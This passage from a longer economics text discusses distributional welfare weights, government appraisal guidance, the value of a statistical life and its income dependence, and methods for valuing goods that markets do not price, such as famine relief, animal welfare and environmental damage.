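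Other researchers infer η from how people deal with risk. Suppose someone with 100,000 has an even chance of losing half of it, an average loss of 25,000. She would pay up to about 29,300 for full insurance if η is 1, and about 33,300 if η is 2. Researchers who know the most she would pay can therefore calculate η, provided that she is cautious only because money matters more to her when she has less of it. If she also dislikes uncertainty for its own sake, the estimate will be too high.

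Saving offers similar evidence, because a saver moves money from one year to another. In the standard model, a household's spending grows each year by

(r − δ) / η,

where r is the real interest rate and δ is the rate at which the household discounts future utility. If r is 4 per cent, δ is 1 per cent and spending grows by 2 per cent, η is 1.5. If δ is 2 per cent, the same growth implies an η of 1. Researchers can separate η from δ by watching how spending responds when interest rates change, but only among households that can save and borrow freely. They also have to assume that the number which governs a household's choices between its own good and bad years is the right one for comparing different households.

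If a legislature wants every taxpayer to lose the same amount of utility, its tax rates imply a judgement about the value of η. Under logarithmic utility, equal sacrifice means that everyone pays the same share of their income. If η is 1.5, a tax of 20 per cent on an income of 50,000 requires about the same sacrifice as a tax of 26.6 per cent on 100,000. A weakness of this method is that legislatures also set taxes to raise revenue and win elections, and a tax schedule does not show whether they aimed for equal sacrifice.

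Ben Groom and David Maddison combined several techniques in 2018 and estimated η at 1.5 for the United Kingdom. For the United States, Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, cites a range of 1.2 to 2.0 from a recent analysis of earlier studies. Across that range, the weight for someone on a tenth of the median income rises from 16 to 100.

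Better data on choices could narrow the range, but Viscusi points out that they can't determine the scale of one person's utility relative to another's. The weighting formula assumes that the scale is the same for everyone, much as Robbins was willing to assume on moral grounds.

### Weights in government guidance

In the United States, Circular A-4 is the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on how to analyse proposed regulations. In November 2023 OMB issued the first revision in twenty years, which allowed agencies to use welfare weights and recommended an η of 1.4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. OMB rescinded it in February 2025, after the change of administration, and reinstated the 2003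 version, which calls for agencies to describe who gains and who loses but doesn't set any weights.

The status of the weights is less clear for Circular A-94, which covers government spending programmes. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added the same weights to that circular in 2023 and had not rescinded it when *Guidance Is Not Enough* appeared in 2025. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) updates one of the circular's appendices, so the circular is still in use, but the update doesn't show that agencies are applying the weights.

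The British government does use weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, sets η at 1.3 and tells officials to adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children before applying the formula. Officials who weight their figures must show the unweighted ones alongside. If a proposal is meant to redistribute, or has highly significant effects on different groups, officials should estimate its effect on each group's welfare, but if the effects are minor, they need only describe them.

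The Treasury uses a second value of η, 1, when it compares people today with people in the future, who will probably be richer. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the plausible range for Britain at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25 for both purposes, partly as a simplification. Raising η from 1 to 1.3 doubles the weight of the poor buyer's money relative to the rich buyer's.

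| η | Who uses or suggests it | Value of the poor buyer's money relative to the rich buyer's | Her weighted bid relative to his |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unweighted analysis | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1 | The Treasury, for comparisons over time | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1.25 | Freeman and Groom | 18 | 6.6 |
| 1.3 | The Treasury, for welfare weights | 20 | 7.4 |
| 1.4 | OMB, in 2023 | 25 | 9.3 |
| 1.6 | The midpoint of Acland's range | 40 | 14.8 |

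### The case against official weights

Viscusi, one of nine experts who reviewed the draft of Circular A-4 for OMB, recommended removing the section on weights. He argued that economists had not agreed on any set of weights, and that the problem of scale made comparisons between people uncertain. Both objections are correct, but they apply equally to an unweighted sum, which implicitly gives richer people's utility more weight.

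His more specific objection is that agencies already correct for income when they value everyone's risk of death at the average willingness to pay. Viscusi reports that if willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, the average is 1.9 times the figure for a worker at the 10th percentile of income and 1.4 times the figure for one at the 25th. An official who multiplied the average by a welfare weight would correct for income twice.

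That is a good reason not to weight averages, and OMB's final text told agencies not to weight these values for reducing the risk of death. But it doesn't justify leaving everything else unweighted. If a safety rule raises the price of cars, each buyer pays the increase, and no averaging has corrected for how much more that money matters to a poor household.

Weights can also make an expensive way of helping poor people look worthwhile. With η at 1.4, a household on a third of the median income has a weight of about 4.7. An official who looked only at the weighted sum would approve a flood barrier that costs taxpayers on the median income 100,000 and saves such a household 25,000. If the taxpayers instead gave the household 30,000 in cash, the household would be better off than with the barrier, and the taxpayers would save 70,000. This is a version of the argument for leaving redistribution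 to taxes, and it has the same weakness: the cash may never arrive. An official can guard against the worst cases by checking whether a direct payment is a realistic alternative.

The other reviewers had doubts too. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (Blomquist 2025) quotes all nine reviewers, including Blomquist himself, and concludes that all but one wanted the unweighted figures to remain the primary analysis. The exception, Christina Romer, took no position on that question but asked agencies to report costs and benefits for each income group before applying any weights. Kenneth Gillingham supported weighting as an option beside the standard analysis. Joseph Aldy worried that a weighted total wouldn't show whether a rule helps or hurts the poorest tenth of households.

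Scott Farrow pointed out that a payment from one person to another adds nothing to the total in an unweighted analysis, because the gain and the loss cancel out, but that in general they cancel only if η is 0. Once weights apply, every payment from a richer person to a poorer one counts as a net benefit, which can outweigh the regulation's intended effects. William Pizer gave an example in which differences between income groups dominated the result in this way.

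Most of these reviewers therefore objected to weighted totals as the headline figure, but generally wanted more information about who gains and who loses. OMB kept the weights in the final version but still required unweighted estimates and, as Febrizio and colleagues note, told agencies not to treat weighted estimates as primary if they were less informative. A table of gains and losses by income group, followed by both totals, would answer Aldy's objection and let readers who prefer a different η calculate their own total.

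### Whether agencies can do it

In 2024, Acland worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. He argues that weighting is feasible for many agencies. The usual method needs only data on a few broad income groups, but he identifies five ways it can go wrong.

The first comes from using the weight at the middle of each income group. Weights fall steeply at low incomes and then more slowly, so the average weight in a group is higher than the weight at its midpoint. Suppose the median income is 70,000, η is 1.6, and households are spread evenly between 20,000 and 50,000. The weight at the midpoint is 3.0, but the average is 3.5. Acland suggests averaging the weight at the midpoint with the mean of the weights at the two ends. In this example that gives 3.8, which is closer but too high.

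Two other errors favour poor households. Using incomes before taxes and benefits exaggerates the gap between rich and poor, and so does using household totals, because poorer households in the United States are smaller on average. Acland adjusts for both with simple formulas. The remaining two errors arise if people, or the effects of the policy, are unevenly spread within an income group. An analyst can correct those only with records of individual people or households, which rarely cover exactly the people a policy affects. The analyst therefore has to find a similar sample and a stand-in for how much each person gains or loses.

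Acland also limits the weights to between 5 and 0.2, which correspond to incomes of about $14,000 and $140,000 after taxes, benefits and an adjustment for household size. About 85 per cent of US households fall between these incomes. Without limits, effects on a few very poor people could outweigh effects on everyone else. He acknowledges that the limits are arbitrary. With them, a dollar counts the same for someone with $2,000 as for someone with $14,000, even though the correction is most needed among the poorest people.

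It can be harder to find out who finally receives a benefit. If a faster railway line raises rents near its stations, landlords may collect much of what low-paid passengers appeared to gain. An analyst who weights the passengers' time savings without accounting for the higher rents would then report a gain to the poor that went mainly to property owners. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines how benefits pass between markets in this way.

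Acland's methods make weighting practical where the data exist, but they don't settle which η to use or whether an official should compare people's utilities.

### Weights set by social judgement

Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed in 2016 that society could choose welfare weights without deriving them from a utility function. A weight could then depend on more than income. For example, voters might give less weight to someone who became rich by luck than to someone who earned the same amount through hard work, or more weight to a person who is poor because of a disability. An analyst would multiply each person's gain or loss from a small tax reform by that person's weight, add up the results, and recommend the reform if the total was positive.

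This is an honest way to present weights because it doesn't disguise a moral judgement as an estimate. But Itai Sher proved in 2024 that such weights lead to inconsistent comparisons of tax policies unless they have the same structure as utilitarian ones. In a small example of how this can happen, officials give Ana and Carl a weight of 1 each. Ben does the same job as Carl, and officials think Ben's claim is stronger when Carl is paid more, so they give Ben a weight of 2 when Carl is rich and 0.5 when Carl is poor. Carl starts off poor.

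1. Officials take 10 from Ben and give 6 to Ana, losing the other 4 in administrative costs. The weighted total is 6 − 5 = 1, so the change passes.
2. They move 100 from Ana to Carl, which makes Carl rich. The weighted total is 0, so they are indifferent.
3. They take 19 from Ana and give 10 to Ben, losing 9. Ben's weight is now 2, so the total is 20 − 19 = 1, and the change passes.
4. They move 100 from Carl back to Ana. The total is again 0.

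No step failed the test, yet Ana is 13 poorer and Ben and Carl have only what they started with. This happens because Ben's weight depends on Carl's income. The standard formula avoids this problem for small changes because each person's weight depends only on their own income and on a median that is the same for everyone. People may care about fairness between colleagues, as Saez and Stantcheva could reply, but Sher's result suggests that changing the weights on people's gains is the wrong way to represent that concern.

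### Ways to avoid choosing η

An analyst can avoid weights by ranking everyone's compensating variations from the largest loss to the largest gain and reporting percentiles, such as the median. Suppose nine poor people would each lose 10 from a policy and one rich person would gain 1,000. The sum is a gain of 910, but the median is a loss of 10. Wealth affects how much people would pay for a change, but not whether it makes them better off, so a rich person can't move the median by being willing to pay more.

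The drawback of this protection is that a positive median means only that most people gain. If nine people would gain 1 and the tenth would lose everything he owns, the median is still positive. Reporting results for the worst-hit tenth as well would show his loss. But this would still rank losses by their money value, so a poor person's loss of 50 would look smaller than a rich person's loss of 500, even if it hurts more.

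Another approach is to score each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, and then add up each option's scores across people. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens set out conditions under which this rule, which they called relative utilitarianism, is the right one. It treats people equally in that everyone's utility has the same range, but the result depends on which options are on the list.

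If the only options are getting the dose and not getting it, both buyers score it 1, and the method can't choose between them. If the analyst adds a better option, in which each buyer's wealth doubles, the dose scores 0.29 for the poor buyer and 0.07 for the rich buyer, which preserves the true ratio of 4. If the best option is instead a gift of 10,000 to each, the dose scores 0.29 for the poor buyer and 0.52 for the rich buyer. The rich buyer's score is higher because the gift is worth far less to him, so the method again gives him the advantage of wealth that it was supposed to remove.

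Some analysts keep the weighting formula but count only income above a subsistence level, as Bar-Gill does. With subsistence at 5,000, the poor buyer has 5,000 to spare and the rich buyer has 95,000. With η at 1, the poor buyer's money then counts 19 times as much as the rich buyer's, instead of 10 times. The adjustment makes sense for necessities, but the weights change sharply when someone's income is close to the subsistence level. With subsistence at 9,000, the poor buyer has only 1,000 to spare, and her money counts 91 times as much. An analyst who uses this method has to defend the subsistence figure as well as η.

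## Valuing risks to life from market choices

Road barriers, vaccines and limits on air pollution mainly reduce people's risk of dying. Shops don't sell that reduction separately, so economists look for choices in which people trade a small risk for money. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year and pays 900 a year more. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the extra pay divided by the extra risk:

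900 / 0.0001 = 9,000,000.

If 10,000 people took the riskier job, each year they would together earn 9 million more and, on average, one more of them would die. The same calculation works for purchases. A driver who pays 450 for a device that lowers her risk of death by 1 in 20,000 has a VSL of at least 9 million, and one who refuses has a lower one.

Few people would accept 9 million, or any sum, in exchange for certain death. If officials knew which of the 10,000 workers would die, that worker would demand more than any project could pay. *How to value a person's life* argues that economists chose to price the risk of death instead of death itself to keep such demands out of their calculations. This method allows a project to count as beneficial even if it kills people. The usual defence of pricing risk is that people routinely accept small risks for money, and that an official planning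 a road rarely knows who will die on it.

Real jobs differ in more than the risk of death, so economists compare the wages of many workers and try to allow for other differences, such as education and injury risk. Even then, Bar-Gill notes, the extra pay reflects what it takes to attract the last worker an employer needs. If these workers are poorer than average, the VSL will be lower than the population average.

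### Why the value rises with income

Let u(w) be the utility of being alive with wealth w, and give death a utility of 0. Cutting a small risk of death by r adds about r × u(w) to a person's average expected utility. Paying m for the cut costs her about m × u′(w), where u′(w) is her marginal utility of money. At the most she would pay, the two are equal, so

VSL = m / r = u(w) / u′(w).

Suppose utility is logarithmic and life with wealth of 1,000 is no better than death, so that u(w) = ln(w/1,000). The poor buyer of the medicine then has a VSL of about 23,000 and the rich buyer about 460,500, or 20 times as much. Extra money adds a tenth as much to his utility as to hers, which accounts for a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the assumption that his life gives him twice as much utility as hers gives her. That factor would be 1.5 if life became no better than death at 100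 instead of 1,000, and we can't tell from wages which threshold is right.

The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by one per cent. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used 953 wage-based estimates from 68 studies and put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found a similar pattern in surveys, with an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* pools 276 wage-based and survey studies. Most of its estimates are at or slightly above 1, but those for low- and middle-income countries range from 1.16 to 2.14.

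The elasticity matters most for the poorest countries, which have few studies of their own. None of the wage studies that Viscusi and Masterman used came from a low-income country. They estimated a VSL of $107,000 for such countries by scaling down a US value of $9.6 million with an elasticity of 1. If Americans earn $60,000 a year and people in another country earn $1,000, scaling down the same US value gives $160,000 with an elasticity of 1, about $21,000 with an elasticity of 1.5, and $1.24 million with an elasticity of 0.5. The last figure is hard to believe because it is over 1,200 years' income.

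Even studies from outside the United States may be weak evidence of local preferences. Their average VSL was $15.6 million, compared with $13.0 million in American studies, although the workers were poorer. Viscusi and Masterman attribute this to publication bias, with researchers elsewhere treating American results as the benchmark for a believable estimate.

The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* sets the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $2.7 million for the world, in 2022 dollars. It recommends an income elasticity of 1 for calculating other countries' values, with 1.5 as a check for poorer countries and 0.5 for richer ones.

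### Walking to cleaner water

*Spring Cleaning* (Kremer, Leino and colleagues, 2011) estimated the value of a child's life in rural Kenya from how far people walked for water. A charity protected springs by encasing them in concrete, in random order, and the researchers followed 184 springs and 1,354 households. Protection cut contamination at the springs by 66 per cent and diarrhoea among young children by about a quarter. Most households could choose between several sources, so the researchers could estimate how much further they would walk to a protected spring.

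On average, a household would give up the equivalent of 32.4 working days a year for protected water. The researchers valued an eight-hour day at about $0.088, which made protection worth $2.96 a year. Under further assumptions about its health benefits, this implied a value of at most $769 per child death averted, or about $24 per year of healthy life. Health planners in poor countries often accept projects that cost $100 to $150 per year of healthy life.

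The dollar figures depend heavily on the value placed on a day of people's time. Kremer and colleagues asked 104 people how much they would pay, and how far they would walk, for a protected spring, and from the answers estimated that value at 7 per cent of a farm labourer's wage. J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, reports $2,715 per death averted using a higher value of time. At the full farm wage of $1.26 a day, the figure would be about $11,000.

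The sacrifice looks much larger when measured in time. At $0.088 a day, $769 is about 8,700 working days, or 35 years of full-time work. An American earning $200 a day who gave up as many days would lose about $1.75 million. A Kenyan household may lose less by giving up a day if there is little paid work to do instead, but much of the gap between $769 and American values comes from converting time into money.

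The researchers also corrected for errors in how long people said they walked, which cut the estimated value of protection to 38 per cent of the uncorrected figure. It is also unclear whether parents knowingly traded walking time against a child's risk of death. Such deaths are rare and have several causes, so a family could easily miss the effect of a cleaner spring. Families with an extra year's experience of protected springs did not value them more highly, though a year may be too short to notice a difference.

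### Crossing to Sierra Leone's airport

Travellers between Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, and its international airport must cross an estuary. León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, surveyed 561 of them in 2012 and recorded 1,793 current and past trips. The ways to cross differed in fare, time and danger.

| Transport | Fare in 2012 | Time in minutes | Deaths per 100,000 passenger trips |
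|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry, including bus | $2 | 100 | 4.43 |
| Water taxi | $40 | 45 | 2.55 |
| Hovercraft | $40 | 40 | 3.88 |
| Helicopter | Not running; previously the dearest option | 12 | 18.41 |

The water taxi costs $38 more than the ferry but saves 55 minutes, worth about $27 to someone earning $29.90 an hour, the average for Africans in the sample. The remaining $11 buys a reduction in the risk of death of 1.88 in 100,000, so this traveller should take the taxi if her value of a statistical life (VSL) is above about $560,000. For someone earning $13 an hour, the threshold is about $1.4 million. Non-Africans earned $47.60 an hour on average, so the time saved would justify the extra fare even if they didn't care about safety.

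León and Miguel combined choices among all the options and allowed for comfort, noise and crowding. They estimated a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the others. The second figure is 1.60 times the first, which is almost the same as the ratio of the groups' average wages. But an earlier version, *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life* (León and Miguel 2013), estimated an income elasticity of the VSL of 1.77, so comparing group averages may miss differences within each group.

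The travellers' beliefs are a more serious problem. The estimates use actual accident rates, but 60 per cent of travellers thought the ferry was the safest option, and 84 per cent of those who chose it gave safety as a reason. The model treats ferry passengers as accepting extra danger to save money, when many of them thought the ferry was safer as well as cheaper.

These travellers were also far from poor. The Africans' average hourly wage was equivalent to about $62,000 a year, more than the median American household's income, and the Sierra Leoneans earned roughly 50 times their country's output per person. The study can therefore inform decisions about airport transport but can't show how a Sierra Leonean farmer values safety.

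### Why similar people give such different answers

In 2019, the research organisation IDinsight surveyed about 2,000 low-income people in Ghana and Kenya for the charity evaluator GiveWell. Interviewers asked how much people would pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, and whether they would prefer a programme that saved lives in their community or one that gave cash to poor families. Answers to the first question implied values in the tens of thousands of dollars per death averted, more than ten times the figure from the Kenyan springs. On the second, many respondents chose saving lives no matter how many families would have received cash instead.

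Part of the difference comes from asking people what they would pay instead of observing what they do. Kremer and colleagues did both, and households' stated willingness to pay for a protected spring averaged $17.64 a year, six times the value inferred from how far they walked for water. People first asked about 500 shillings gave answers nearly twice as high as those first asked about 250, so many were probably guessing.

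But multiplying the $769 estimate by six would only raise it to about $4,600. The rest of the gap may exist because the studies measured different things. IDinsight told respondents about the risk, while families near the springs had to notice it themselves. Respondents choosing between community programmes were also spending someone else's money, so their own budgets didn't limit their answers. Across the wider literature, the OECD found no significant difference between stated and observed values, so the details of these studies are a more likely explanation than a general tendency to exaggerate.

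Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, argue that observed choices aren't automatically better evidence than stated ones. People in dangerous jobs may have unusual attitudes to risk, and most people are bad at judging small probabilities. They instead showed about 3,000 Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story gave an income and an age at death between 60 and 90, both varied at random, so respondents didn't have to judge small risks such as 1 in 10,000.

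This method also makes a person's answer depend less on her wealth, because a poor respondent can choose a longer life without paying for it. Respondents preferred stories with longer lives and higher incomes. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life 74 per cent of the time, so individual answers were noisy. The paper doesn't report how much income people would give up for another year of life.

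The study's main question was whether a language model could predict these preferences. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered directly, its choices implied a value of longevity relative to income about 45 per cent higher than the human value, but this gap could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, the gap was about 127 per cent and statistically significant. The model is therefore a doubtful substitute for asking people, especially poor people outside the United States, whom the study did not include.

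### The 1995 climate dispute

In 1995, giving poorer people's deaths a lower value caused a public dispute at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. The economist David Pearce led a chapter on the costs of climate damage that drew on studies valuing a death at about $1.5 million in rich countries and at a tenth of that or less in the poorest. On those figures, preventing one death in a rich country was worth as much as preventing ten or more in the poorest countries.

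Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a campaign group in London, attacked the figures, and India and other developing countries objected. Pearce and his co-authors kept them in the chapter. But the summary that governments approved stated that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries, and that the value of life had meaning beyond money.

The objectors were right to reject the comparison. People in poor countries did little to cause climate change and never agreed to bear its risks, so the relevant measure is their WTA, not their WTP. The lower values also rank deaths by income unless an analyst corrects for money mattering more to the poor. If the VSL rises in proportion to income and η is 1, this correction makes every death count equally, because a country with a tenth of the income has a tenth of the VSL but each dollar there counts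 ten times as much.

According to the OECD, most studies of climate damage still scale the value of a statistical life (VSL) to each country's average income, though some researchers use a single value for everyone.

### Separate values, one value or no money value

Suppose an air filter costs $10 million and would prevent 2 deaths in a rich city or 20 in a poor one. The table uses Viscusi and Masterman's values per death prevented, $6.4 million for high-income countries and $420,000 for lower-middle-income ones, and the OECD's world value of $2.7 million.

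| Method | Benefit in the rich city | Benefit in the poor city |
|---|---|---|
| A separate value for each city | 12.8 million | 8.4 million |
| One value for both | 5.4 million | 54 million |
| Counting deaths | 2 | 20 |

If an outside donor is paying, using separate values for the two cities leads to a bad decision. The donor would favour the rich city, although the same money would prevent ten times as many deaths in the poor one.

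If each city pays for its own filter, separate values make more sense. The filter costs the poor city's residents 500,000 for each death averted, and their choices suggest that they would rather keep the money. An official who used the world value would make them buy it anyway, and would also stop the rich city from buying a filter its residents want. Cass Sunstein likewise argued in *Valuing Life: A Plea for Disaggregation* (2004) that if agencies base the value of life on willingness to pay, they should let it vary with the person and the risk, as willingness to pay does.

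His argument is convincing when people understand the danger and bear the cost themselves. It is weaker if residents don't know what the air is doing to them, or if the VSL is only extrapolated from American wages. There can also be political reasons for using one value across countries. The OECD recommends separate values by default, but suggests that a single one may suit a group such as the European Union, whose members set policy together.

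Counting deaths avoids putting a price on anyone's life, but it can't show whether the filter is worth 10 million. A planner who funds anything that costs less than $150 per year of healthy life is again putting a money value on life. The planner also has to decide whether to count deaths or years of life. If the 20 people saved in the poor city would each live 5 more years, and the 2 saved in the rich city are children who would each live another 70, the filter saves 100 years of life in the poor city and 140 in the rich one.

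In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) value years of life in years of poverty instead of money. They surveyed 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries and found that both the average and the median respondent would accept no more than about two years in poverty for one more year of life. On that basis, a lockdown that saved 100,000 years of life but caused 300,000 years of poverty would do more harm than good. Using years of poverty avoids giving more weight to people with more money, but the survey didn't cover low-income countries, where people have the most experience of poverty.

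American agencies have generally used the same value for rich and poor people. In the mid-2010s, according to Viscusi and Masterman, the Department of Transportation, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Environmental Protection Agency all used values between $9.4 million and $9.7 million. The Department of Transportation has since raised its figure to $13.7 million in 2024 dollars. In January 2026, however, the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on gas turbines without putting a dollar value on the deaths avoided by reducing fine particles and ozone, saying that the estimates were too uncertain. The agency still counted the industry's costs in dollars, so avoiding those deaths added nothing to the benefits it compared with them.

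## Valuing what people cannot or will not buy

A comparison of costs and benefits can easily leave out wants that never lead to a purchase, just as it can leave out the deaths avoided by the gas-turbine rule. These wants fall into four main cases, and each calls for different evidence.

| What purchases leave out | Why nobody buys it | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| The needs of people with no money | They have nothing to bid | Death rates, nutrition, wages compared with food prices |
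| The interests of young children, animals and future people | They can't trade | Studies of what benefits them, and a judgement about how much they count |
| Shared goods, such as clean air | Nobody can buy a separate share | Related purchases, or surveys |
| Friendship or a sacred place | People reject the exchange | Their reasons, and what protection would cost |

### People with nothing to bid

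Suppose a third person would gain 0.5 units of utility from the dose of medicine, more than either of the other buyers, but owns only 10. Under logarithmic utility, she would bid 3.93. With η at 1, her welfare weight is 5,500, and her weighted bid of about 21,600 is higher than the other two. An official who caps weights at 5, as Acland does, would count her bid as about 20. If she owned nothing, she would bid nothing, and her weighted bid would be zero whatever her weight.

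Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, describes what this meant in 1943 in Bengal, then a province of British India, where a famine killed about three million people by his estimate. He calculated that the supply of rice and wheat per person was about 9 per cent higher that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. (1941 was a poor year, however, and the rice supply in 1943 was about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years.)

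What changed was who could pay for rice. War spending raised incomes in the army, industry and construction, and the wholesale price of rice in Calcutta nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943. In one rural district, a farm labourer's daily wage bought roughly 5 pounds of rice in December 1941 but little more than 1 pound in May 1943. A barber had to give more than five haircuts to buy the rice that one haircut had bought before.

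In Calcutta, employers and the government supplied workers with food at controlled or subsidised prices. The government bought rice in the rural districts at market prices from March 1943 to help feed the city, and prices there rose sharply. In a large survey, 9.6 per cent of fishing families and 4.6 per cent of farm labourers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944. Among peasant and share-cropper families, who could eat the rice they grew, 1.3 per cent did.

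Sen saw nothing extraordinary in food leaving a starving region, as it left Ireland in the 1840s. He wrote that market demands "are not reflections of biological needs or psychological desires", because they depend on what people have to exchange. This is Smith's distinction between effectual and absolute demand, applied to starving people.

Historians still dispute how much a food shortage contributed to the famine. Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, notes that Bengal's rice crop was barely enough for subsistence even in normal years. When officials searched for hoarded rice, they found only 100,000 tons in large stocks, about 1 per cent of a normal harvest. Sen may therefore have underestimated the shortage. But a shortage explains why some people had to go without, not why fishing families became destitute seven times as often as peasants.

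The ratio of wages to rice prices would have given a better warning than sales figures alone, which could have been read as a sign that villagers had lost interest in rice. In the same rural district, this ratio had fallen to 38 per cent of its earlier level by November 1942. It partly recovered over the winter, then fell to 24 per cent in May.

### Children, animals and future people

A small child's purchases would be poor evidence of what she needs, even if she were given money. Her parents buy on her behalf, and what they spend depends on their own wealth, knowledge and concern for her. The Kenyan study of protected springs valued children's lives this way, by how far their families would walk for cleaner water. Measurements of a child's health, growth and learning are more direct evidence of what benefits her.

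A shopper who pays extra for free-range eggs shows how much she cares about hens and how much she can afford, but not how much the hens gain. Marian Dawkins and other animal-welfare scientists have studied what animals want by making them work for it, for example by pushing a heavy door. If a hen pushes as hard to reach a nest as to reach food after several hours without eating, the nest evidently matters to her. Effort replaces money in these tests, so wealth can't distort the result. But a hen can't judge the benefits of a vaccination, and the test doesn't show whether a nest matters more to her than straw does to a pig.

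People who will live in 200 years can't make choices yet. An investor who can earn 3 per cent a year would pay about 2,700 today for a benefit worth 1 million in 200 years. That interest rate comes from trades between living people, so it can't show how much the benefit will matter to those who receive it. An economist could reply that 2,700 invested now would grow to 1 million and compensate them for losing the benefit. This reply has the same weakness as the Kaldor-Hicks test, because they would be compensated only if someone set the money aside and left it invested for two centuries.

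### Inferring the value of shared goods

If a city cleans its air, every resident benefits, including those who paid nothing. Each has a reason to let others pay, so voluntary contributions will understate how much residents want clean air. Economists look instead for private spending that depends on the shared good.

The travel-cost method estimates the value of a place to its visitors from what they spend to reach it. Suppose a lake is free to enter, and people in a nearby town, where the return trip costs 5, each visit eight times a year, while people in a similar town farther away, where it costs 10, each visit six times. If visits keep falling at the same rate as the cost rises, they will stop when the trip costs 25. The area under this demand curve and above the cost of the trip gives a yearly consumer surplus of 80 for each person in the nearer town and 45 for each person in the farther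 one.

Analysts usually include the value of travel time and base it on wages, so a rich visitor's hour counts for more. Someone who can't afford the trip appears to have no interest in the lake. The method can also mislead if people who love the lake move closer to it.

House prices can be used to estimate the value of clean air. If a house on a clean street sells for 206,000 and an otherwise identical house on a smoky street sells for 200,000, the market price of cleaner air is 6,000. A family that chooses the smoky street may want clean air just as much but need the 6,000 for other things, or may not know that the smoke is harmful. An official who valued clean air by what each street's residents had paid for it would clean the richer street first.

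### Asking people what they would pay

People may also value a coast they will never visit. Economists call this passive-use value. It hardly shows in what people buy, so researchers ask about it directly. In a contingent valuation survey, they describe a programme and ask people what they would pay for it, or whether they would vote for it at a given cost.

The method became important in lawsuits after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Richard Carson led a survey for the state government in which interviewers described a plan to about a thousand Americans. Under the plan, escort ships would prevent another such spill over the next ten years. Each person said whether they would vote for it if it raised their household's taxes once by a stated amount, which varied randomly from person to person. The median household would pay about $31, which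 adds up to roughly $2.8 billion across the country.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration then asked a panel of experts whether such surveys were reliable enough for assessing damages. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, concluded that a good survey could be a starting point for a court, though not the final word. Their guidelines tell researchers to:

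- interview people, preferably face to face, instead of posting a questionnaire;
- ask for a yes-or-no vote at a stated cost, because people who can name any sum may exaggerate to make a point;
- remind people of their budgets and of similar places that are undamaged;
- let people decline to answer, and ask those who vote why they voted as they did;
- ask what people would pay to prevent damage, even though the least they would accept is the correct measure for damage that has already happened.

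The last rule is meant to keep estimates low, because the panel thought people would exaggerate the compensation they needed. People also tend to overstate what they would pay. In an experiment on protecting two rivers in Montana, more people said they would contribute than actually gave when researchers asked for cash, although the hypothetical and actual contributions were similar in size.

A more serious problem is that answers may hardly change with the size of the benefit. In one study that the panel discussed, people said they would pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. If that sum were $80, they would be valuing each bird at 4 cents in the first case and 0.04 cents in the second. Some critics think people are paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. Defenders of the method point out that the interviewers described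 2,000 birds as much less than 1 per cent of the population and 200,000 as about 2 per cent, which may have sounded equally small.

Later tests have given mixed results, which supports the panel's advice to treat a survey as unreliable if its answers don't vary enough with the scale of the damage.

Someone may also vote no because she thinks the oil company should pay. An analyst who records this protest as a value of zero treats her as not caring about the coast, though she may care a great deal. If the analyst drops her answer instead, he assumes that she is like the people who accepted the question. Arrow and colleagues warned that dropping many such answers can leave an unrepresentative sample.

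### Why survey answers still depend on wealth

A survey answer depends on wealth in the same way as a bid. If two people would gain equally from protecting a coast, one with wealth of 10,000 might pay 10 for it and one with 100,000 might pay 100. If they were asked to vote on a tax of 60 to protect it, the richer person would vote yes and the poorer one no. Reminding people of their budgets makes their answers more realistic, but also more dependent on their wealth.

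*Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (Banzhaf, 2026) applied revealed-preference methods to a survey about ecosystems damaged by acid rain in the southern Appalachian Mountains. The survey offered 1,512 people a series of choices between doing nothing and paying higher taxes for a programme to restore streams, forests and bird populations.

Such choices can limit an estimate. Suppose a household would pay $40 to restore 10,000 streams but refuses to pay $150 for 20,000. If more streams are always at least as good, the most it would pay for 15,000 is between $40 and $150. An analyst who also assumes that every stream is worth the same to the household can narrow the range to between $60 and $112.50, but the extra precision comes from the assumption.

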